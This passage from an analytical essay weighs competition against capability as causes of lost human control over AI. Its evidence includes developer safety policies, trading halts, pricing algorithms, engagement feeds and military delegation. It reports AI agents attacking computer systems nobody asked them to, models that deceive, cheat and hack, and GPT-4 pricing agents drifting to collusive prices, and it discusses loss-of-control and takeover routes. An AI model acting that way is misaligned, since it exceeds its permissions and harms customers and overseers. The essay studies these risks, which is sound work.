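The laboratories in this model hurry because each wants to win the commercial prize and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it second would close less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If only one laboratory holds back, the others slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller than under a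 common rule.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the follower in the 2013 model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. But a game can't show what people would choose if the disaster were real.

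### What developers have said and done

Two leading AI companies have safety policies that take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its models need. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what other developers do.

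Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in a February 2026 revision, which also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that he saw little sense in making commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead.

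This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety promises, because a company gave competition as its reason. But companies have an interest in blaming their rivals. *Catastrophe through Chaos* predicts that everyone in a race will say somebody else forced them to act, and that some of them will be wrong.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing down. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time Fudenberg and Koh wrote about it in September.

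That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for slower progress, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

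The plan had three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because the law restricts some cooperation between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

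Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI would probably reply that lessons from AI that can't yet take over may not apply to AI that can. In that case, a pause would help only if it lasted until researchers had much better methods.

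In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development overall. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by waiting 90 days alone, but would keep it if every company had to wait. Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

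*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the September call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. A company gives up little by supporting such a call until somebody proposes a rule that binds it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of the November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

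David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. In October he had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for the leading companies, but he expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups.

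This criticism of the draft is fair, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing power gets cheaper. Raising the threshold over time would fix this. The criticism isn't an argument against slowing the few companies in the lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A company in the lead might well want everyone to slow down, either because it fears what it is building or because it wants to protect its position. The proposal would benefit Anthropic in either case, so the company's motives are hard to judge from the proposal alone.

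Anthropic had also given a reason for not pausing alone. According to a report quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company said that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front without creating the wider public discussion that was missing. Gan's model supports the claim about who leads, although in that model one laboratory's restraint still reduces the danger somewhat.

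### Safeguards that companies kept or added

Competition doesn't always make companies drop burdensome safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its use in making weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse to ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. Both companies were competing hard for customers at the time.

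Since September 2026, Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information. In September, six AI and chip companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the accord has no penalties, and Gan notes that it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

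Amodei argues that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fit this account, though government pressure could also explain them. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

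The safeguards that companies have kept or added take money and staff time, but most don't delay the next model by much. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and keeping such a promise could make a company lose its lead. This roughly matches the race models, in which teams give up precautions that slow them down. The examples are few, though, and most of the safeguards added in 2025 protect against people misusing AI, not against AI escaping control. A company that held back a finished model for months while a rival released its own would be much stronger evidence against the competition view.

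### A strategy that uses both causes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives competition and capability separate roles in how people could lose control of AI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI.

One route to loss of control doesn't require superintelligence and results almost entirely from competition. Companies and armies hand over decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals, until people can't switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods.

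Another route to loss of control is the speed-up that could follow once AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control by default if anyone runs this process at full speed, because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely practise the later stages. They also mention a third route, in which somebody deliberately releases a dangerous AI.

In the second route, rivalry changes how much risk leaders will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials facing defeat by a rival might accept a risk more than 30,000 times as high. Competition would then explain why a country started a process that the AI's capability made impossible to reverse.

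Wars between smaller powers might create similar pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that such wars could lead governments to use AI they can't reliably control, or to give AI tasks they have too few people to do. They call this their most speculative hypothesis and don't estimate its probability. The hypothesis depends on these countries obtaining highly capable AI, and armies at war may prefer weapons that behave predictably.

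Hendrycks and colleagues propose a remedy aimed mostly at the race. They don't expect a voluntary pause to work, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other had paused. They also reject a single national project to build superintelligence, since rivals would see it as a threat and attack it. Instead, they expect each major power to deter the others from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

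Deterrence of this kind might prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop people from gradually coming to depend on ordinary AI. In another part of the strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues urge countries to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, which could even encourage that dependence. They say armies should integrate AI carefully and keep meaningful human control over it, but by their own account of the first route, competitive pressure erodes that control.

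## What trading, pricing and recommendation algorithms show

Financial firms, shops and social media companies handed important decisions to computer programs years before anyone had a capable AI agent. Programs now do most of the buying and selling on stock exchanges, set petrol prices in many towns, and pick the next video for billions of people. None of these programs has more general intelligence than people do. The capability view therefore predicts that people can take the decisions back after serious mistakes, while the competition view predicts that they would lose too much to rivals by doing so.

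The relevant questions in each case are what the algorithms did better than people, whether competition drove the handover, what control people lost, and whether and how they regained it.

### The race to trade first

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people still handled the large majority of financial trades. Computers took over partly because they were cheaper, so even an exchange with no rivals would probably have automated. Most of the fall in trading costs came early in the change, but trading firms went on paying to become faster, first by thousandths of a second, then by millionths and billionths.

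In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race for speed on the way exchanges process orders. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share in London at £10.00, and a price change in Chicago makes the share worth £10.02. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms that see the same news try to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. If the seller and five snipers are equally fast, the seller cancels in time only once in six attempts, and it has to charge all its customers slightly more to cover its losses. The firms all have the same information, but each pays for faster equipment because a slower firm would lose nearly every time.

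They propose collecting orders for a tenth of a second and then matching them all at once. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster would then benefit only if news came in the last 10 millionths of a second before the cut-off, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Without such a change, faster trading doesn't reduce the profit firms compete for. In one common trade between Chicago and New York, the typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the average profit per opportunity hardly changed.

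Ordinary market data omit messages that arrive too late, so researchers used to see only the winners of these races. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) also obtained the failed messages from nine weeks of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

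About 22% of trading in FTSE 100 shares took place in these races, and six firms won 82% of them. The average prize was only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The races cost investors roughly £5 on a trade of £100,000.

Trading firms' competition for speed is good evidence for part of the competition view. The machines were superior only at reacting quickly, and firms kept buying faster ones because their rivals did. A firm that had a person approve each order would lose every race. But the harm is small, and firms still decide what their programs trade and can switch them off.

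Exchanges could end the speed race by changing one rule, but many of them sell fast connections to the traders who are racing. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to protect slower traders. Taiwan's stock exchange, by contrast, switched from matching orders in batches every few seconds to continuous trading in March 2020, to align with other large markets.

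### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, took nearly five months to explain it. They released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The trouble started in Chicago with the E-mini, a contract that investors use to bet on large American companies' shares or to insure against a fall in them. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account, which gives this sequence (in New York time):

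- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owns. The program aims for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- 2:32 to 2:45: The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Some of the buyers sell shares at the same time, which carries the fall into the stock market.
- 2:45:28: Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers pause trading in the contract for five seconds.
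- 2:45:33: Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise.
- 2:40 to 3:00: In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from where they stood at 2:40.
- 3:08: The E-mini is back almost to where it was before the drop, and most shares have recovered too.

At its steepest, the price fell too fast for anyone to step in. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, said it dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second just before the pause.

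The selling program's volume rule probably made the fall worse. If trading rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even if no new investors have arrived. Much of the extra volume that afternoon came from fast trading firms passing contracts among themselves. According to the official report, in the 14 seconds before the pause these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

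Kirilenko and colleagues examined all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the contract that week and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These 16 didn't significantly change how they traded as prices fell, so their programs hadn't broken down. But their usual trading couldn't absorb an order to sell 75,000 contracts. Together they never held more than about 4,000, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought.

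CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the large sale made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. This is a fair reason to doubt that one seller was the only cause, but the day's volume is weak evidence of how many buyers there were in those 13 minutes.

Competition was only part of the cause. The fast firms won much of the business by trading quickly and holding very little, and none of them had a duty to keep buying when prices fell. But no rival forced the mutual fund group to ignore the price. Crashes can also happen without fast machines. In October 1987, share prices fell by more than 20% in a day and took about two years to recover. In 2010, automation made both the crash and the recovery much faster.

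### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors, and Knight had written software so that its customers could take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician installed the software on seven servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had switched on the old code. That code had originally counted completed trades so that it would stop when an order was full, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code.

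Knight Capital's eighth server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Human review failed repeatedly at Knight. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no alarm and didn't show the limits, so viewers had to know them already. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old code there as well. An automatic stop would have done better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to the system that sent the orders. An SEC rule of November 2010 already required controls of this kind.

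Carelessness is enough to explain the error, because checking the eighth server would have taken minutes. Competition may explain the hurry. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on 3 July, and a firm that wasn't ready four weeks later might have lost customers.

The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year it had merged with another trading firm. Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI that is hard to remove, but in this case competition drove out a careless company, because most of the damage fell on the company itself.

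### Trading halts

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial of "circuit breakers" for individual shares, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. If a share's price moved too far too fast, trading in it stopped for five minutes. An exchange could already halt trading in a share, but the others were free to continue. The new pauses applied to all exchanges at once, like a penalty that covers both insurance firms instead of only one.

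A single mistaken trade could set off the first version. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that keeps trades within a price band. If, for more than 15 seconds, trading can't take place inside the band, it pauses for five minutes, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*.

The replacement also has flaws. On 24 August 2015 it caused nearly 1,300 trading halts, some of which made it harder for traders to work out what funds were worth. A separate market-wide halt worked more smoothly in March 2020, when it stopped trading on four days for 15 minutes each time.

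The halts are good evidence that people can keep control, since circuit breakers are one of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A halt costs each firm little because its rivals have to stop too. But halts work only because all the traders depend on exchanges that are under one regulator's authority. In Critch's Flash War story, nobody has the authority to pause both countries' weapons.

The halts gave people back the power to set limits on trading, but programs still make the trading decisions, and other programs determine when to stop them.

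### Pricing programs that stop competing

Trading programs compete too hard over speed. With programs that set prices, the danger is that they will hardly compete at all.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn this on their own. Two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products, sometimes trying a price at random and otherwise choosing the one that past results favoured. They started with no information about the market, couldn't send each other messages, and had no instructions to cooperate. In the main test, they made about 85% of the extra profit that acting as a monopoly would have brought them over ordinary competition. For example, if each would have earned 10 under competition and 20 under a shared monopoly, each would have made about 18.5.

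The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to lower its price, the other lowered its own, and both prices rose again over the next few rounds. More sellers made this harder but didn't prevent it. The figure fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

A fast response from a rival is enough to discourage price cuts, even if the sellers have no agreement. Two petrol stations, for example, might each earn €100 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €130 a day until the rival responds, and after that both earn €70. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first station gains €30 before the price war starts. If the rival's program responds in five minutes, the gain is about 10 cents, so neither station has much reason to cut its price.

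German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues couldn't find out which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. In the 2020 version of their study, adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs took time to learn not to undercut each other.

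Stations with no competitors gained nothing from the software, so it can't simply have been better at estimating what drivers would pay. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations were using the software.

Calvano's result may not apply outside the laboratory. His programs needed about 850,000 rounds to learn, or eight years at one price change every five minutes, although a seller could train its program in a simulation first. The result also depends on how the programs are designed. John Asker and colleagues found that prices stayed close to competitive levels when programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices they hadn't chosen.

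Language models can arrive at high prices without the long training. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) asked copies of GPT-4 to set prices in a simulated market, and the copies reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The agents in Anthropic's experiment that matched one another's prices to the penny behaved similarly.

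These findings complicate the competition view. Rivalry may have led the petrol companies to buy the software, since a station that changes its prices by hand reacts slowly to its neighbours. But once both stations have it, they keep it because it earns them more, not because they fear falling behind. Drivers lose, because the stations' rivalry had protected them. The competition view usually recommends that rivals agree to hold back, but in a market like this one such an agreement would itself harm customers. Anyone who wants companies to cooperate on AI safety therefore has to explain how they could do so without also cooperating on prices.

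Owners quickly correct a pricing program when its mistakes embarrass them, but not when the mistakes are profitable and hidden from customers. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs were each setting the price of a biology book based on the other's price. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other 1.27 times, so the price rose by about 27% each time both had updated. It reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed, and then fell to about $106.

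Authorities have had more success with sellers that share information than with independent programs that learn to avoid price wars, because competition law mostly prohibits agreements and these programs haven't made one. The United States sued RealPage in 2024 over software that used landlords' private data to recommend rents, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the company's use of recent private data.

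### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Recommendation programs predict what each person will click on, watch or reply to better than any human editor. Social media companies rank posts largely by these predictions of "engagement", because time on the platform brings in advertising revenue. Engagement is an easily measured goal of the kind Christiano worried about, and it can differ from what users value.

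In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the engagement ranking had chosen for them and posts from a newest-first feed. Among the political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first feed. Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, but they didn't prefer the ranked political posts. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it also seemed to show people fewer posts from the other side.

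These differences are moderate, and people's statements aren't always a better guide to what they value than their behavior. Someone may ask for serious news but enjoy gossip more. Still, users had no practical way to correct the program if its predictions of what they valued were wrong.

Platforms had reasons to rank by engagement even without much rivalry. YouTube made watch time its main measure in 2012, when it had no close competitor in online video. Rivalry had a clearer effect after TikTok's success. Instagram copied TikTok's short videos in 2020 and by 2022 was filling people's feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow. That July, it cut back on these posts after users complained. The same week, its parent company, Meta, told investors it expected to more than double the share of recommended content by the end of 2023.

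During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. This suggests that a platform would lose users' time to rivals if it alone gave up algorithmic ranking, as the competition view predicts. But the newest-first feeds made no measurable difference to how politically polarised users were, so it's unclear how much harm the ranking had been doing.

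Platforms can make smaller corrections with almost no loss of user activity. Facebook used to count an angry-face reaction as five likes when it ranked posts. In September 2020 it cut the weight to zero. According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

Since August 2023 the European Union has required all large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. Users have regained a choice, but companies can still keep engagement ranking as the default.

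### Why none of these losses could prove permanent

People regained control fastest when the system's owner was losing money, as at Knight, where managers wanted the trades to stop as much as anyone did. Petrol companies and social media platforms profit from what their programs do while others bear the harm, and people have regained control over those programs slowly and only in part. Having an authority that could bind every competitor at once also helped.

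The competition view is right that rivalry can move decisions to machines faster than people can follow, and that companies rarely take those decisions back. The trading halts fit this view less well, because people restored limits within weeks while competition was as strong as ever. People who can stop a market and rewrite its rules haven't lost control of it, even though the halts deal only with extreme cases and everything else stayed automated.

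None of the cases could have shown a permanent loss of control. Each program did one job and had no means of resisting its owner or a regulator, and people still ran the courts, parliaments and agencies that restrained it. On the competition view, the loss would become permanent only once AI had replaced people in most of those roles. The evidence is also selective. Researchers could study the London races because the British regulator could legally demand the exchange's messages, and the flash crash because the American regulator held a record of every trade. If companies or their machines had become strong enough to withhold this data, nobody could have carried out these studies.

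| Case | What the machines did better | Did competition drive the handover? | What people lost | Was it regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed race in trading | React in millionths of a second | Partly: lower costs drove automation, and rivalry drove the race for speed | Approval of each trade, and about $5 billion a year | Mostly not, though IEX slows orders down |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Trade quickly | Partly | Orderly prices for about half an hour | Yes: a five-second pause, recovery by 3:08 p.m., and new halts within five weeks |
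| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders quickly | Possibly, through a tight deadline | One firm's control of its own orders | Yes, after 45 minutes, but too late to save the firm's independence |
| Pricing programs | Watch rivals constantly and reply at once | Perhaps at first, but higher profits keep them in use | Customers' protection from high prices | Partly: authorities act against shared data but rarely against independent learning |
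| Recommendation programs | Predict what each person will click on or watch | Partly, and more so after TikTok's success | Users' say over what they see | Partly: companies made small corrections, and the EU has required an alternative since 2023 |

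## How far armies and firms have handed decisions to machines

Armies might find it harder than trading firms to take decisions back from machines, because nobody can halt both sides of a war as an exchange can halt trading. AI agents raise the same problem outside war and trading, because they can take over many kinds of work.

### Why rivals copy what works

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term "military–economic adaptationism" for a mechanism by which technology could shape societies without anyone choosing the result. States and companies try different tools and ways of organising themselves. Those that find something more effective win wars or gain customers, and the others copy them, lose influence or disappear. Although a ruler can refuse a weapon or a town can refuse a railway, societies that refuse effective technologies tend not to last over centuries of rivalry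 among many states, so those that remain look increasingly alike.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* found some support for this in two centuries of data. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which the paper attributes to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. But a government can adopt a technology without delegating decisions to it, as when it builds telephone lines and people still decide what to say on them.

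Some societies have held back from developing weapons. Firearms helped decide Japan's civil wars in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended those wars, they tightly controlled gunmaking, and Japanese guns barely improved for two hundred years, though farmers kept many to protect their crops. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. The shoguns could safely restrict gunmaking because they had no serious rival at home and little contact with rivals abroad, which fits Dafoe's mechanism well.

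Poison gas fits the competition explanation less well. Britain and Germany both had large stocks in the Second World War, but neither used gas against the other's troops, even when facing defeat. Each expected retaliation, and gas was hard to use effectively. So restraint can survive extreme rivalry if a weapon offers little lasting advantage. Restraint is more fragile when the advantage is larger or the threat grows. More than 160 countries had joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because of the threat from Russia.

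### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

Early-warning computers have reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening several times. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into a live American system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

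The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear retaliation. According to people who worked on the project, Soviet designers considered a system that would launch missiles without any human decision, but the leadership rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which began operating in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

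Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even a successful first strike had less reason to act on an uncertain warning. In this case, delegating part of the decision could give people more time to make the rest of it.

Four decades of dangerous Cold War rivalry didn't push either superpower to remove people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Supporters of the competition view can explain this, because launching a few minutes sooner gains a country little if its submarines can retaliate anyway, while a mistake could destroy it. But people had only minutes to decide, and they relied on information from machines. Proxy conflicts moved more slowly. None became a war between the superpowers, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute partly to leaders having hours to decide and direct contact with the other side. They expect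 AI to shorten that time.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

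The two countries gave up little in the 2024 statement, since neither had much to gain from letting a machine launch its missiles. They would give up far more by promising to keep humans involved in all military decisions. The meaning of that promise would also depend on the word "involved", since an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets at once is involved in choosing them.

### Delegation on the battlefield

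Navies long ago stopped requiring a person to approve each shot when there is almost no time to decide. A missile flying just above the sea at the speed of sound may come into view only 25 kilometres away, which leaves a ship a little over a minute to respond. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at such a missile by itself, although people decide when to switch it on.

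Having a person approve a machine's decision doesn't help much if that person has only seconds to decide and no independent information. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. Its crew accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both sides a strong reason to delegate. Many small attack drones lose contact with their pilots just before they reach the target, so Ukrainian companies added software that can follow a target once the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that the software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that refused such guidance would need around five times as many drones for the same number of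 hits. The pilot gives up fairly little control, though, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

Both armies also kept pilots in control of some drones by connecting drone and pilot with many kilometres of optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. The cable adds weight and can snag, but it works. Rivalry forced both sides to deal with jamming, and delegating decisions to the drone was only one way to do so.

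Software took over more of the work of drone attacks in 2025. Programs from the Ukrainian company Swarmer let a few drones divide up an attack and decide among themselves when each should strike, after a person had chosen the target and authorised the attack. In early 2026 Ukraine began offering allies its combat data for training AI, and this training could also help software find targets. As far as public reporting shows, a person still chose the target in most attacks at that point.

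Human approval can also become a formality when the enemy is much weaker. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that in Gaza they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they rushed because their commanders wanted more targets than the staff could properly examine, not because Israel was competing with an equal.

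Armies have mostly kept people involved in decisions where a mistake would be ruinous for their own side and a short delay would do little harm. They have removed people where a delay of seconds could mean losing a ship or drone. Who suffers from a mistake also seems to matter, since a wrongly chosen target in a weaker country does much less damage to the army that chose it than a mistaken nuclear launch would.

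Delegating decisions hasn't yet made soldiers unnecessary. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that when two sides have similar technology and are fighting for survival, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can settle the war. It therefore disputes the common assumption that the United States can win wars with more machines and fewer people. Ukraine fits this argument so far, because both armies have used drones in enormous numbers and still need infantry badly. At least for now, that weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states will stop needing their citizens to fight. But a shortage of people is also a reason to delegate, and Kempkey and colleagues expect it to matter most in long wars that have worn down a state's administration. They add that the effect could be much smaller, or even reversed, if AI supported human decision-makers instead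 of replacing them.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, doesn't think the United States and China are in an AI arms race. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that the real contest is over whose armed forces can adapt their habits to the technology. But the amount armies spend on AI is a poor measure of how much they delegate to it, because software that selects targets may cost very little. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, where there are no supply lines to slow anyone down.

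### Why factories took decades to use electricity well

Companies can be slow to change even when they have plenty of competitors. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer, which had so far done little for productivity, with the electric motor. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had built those factories around a steam engine that turned long shafts, with belts running to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.

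Factories gained most from electricity when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This became common only in the 1920s, partly because owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked. Competition did not force these companies to change quickly when they had to rebuild their factories to do so.

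AI has spread faster in some trades than in others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of software developers said they used AI every day. Figures for the whole economy are much lower. The US Census Bureau found in mid-2025 that about 9% of companies had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Around the end of the year the figure was about 18%, but the Bureau had widened the question to cover any business function. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's developer interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

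Older software projects, like old factories, seem to benefit less from new technology. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more code changes in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was about 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Newer projects also used more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the difference.

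### How much people let AI agents do

Adoption figures don't distinguish a company that uses AI to tidy its e-mails from one that lets AI run its warehouse. Records from AI agents are a better measure of delegation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before each action unless its user chose otherwise. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

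Across all agents on the developer interface, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude judged each action in isolation. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

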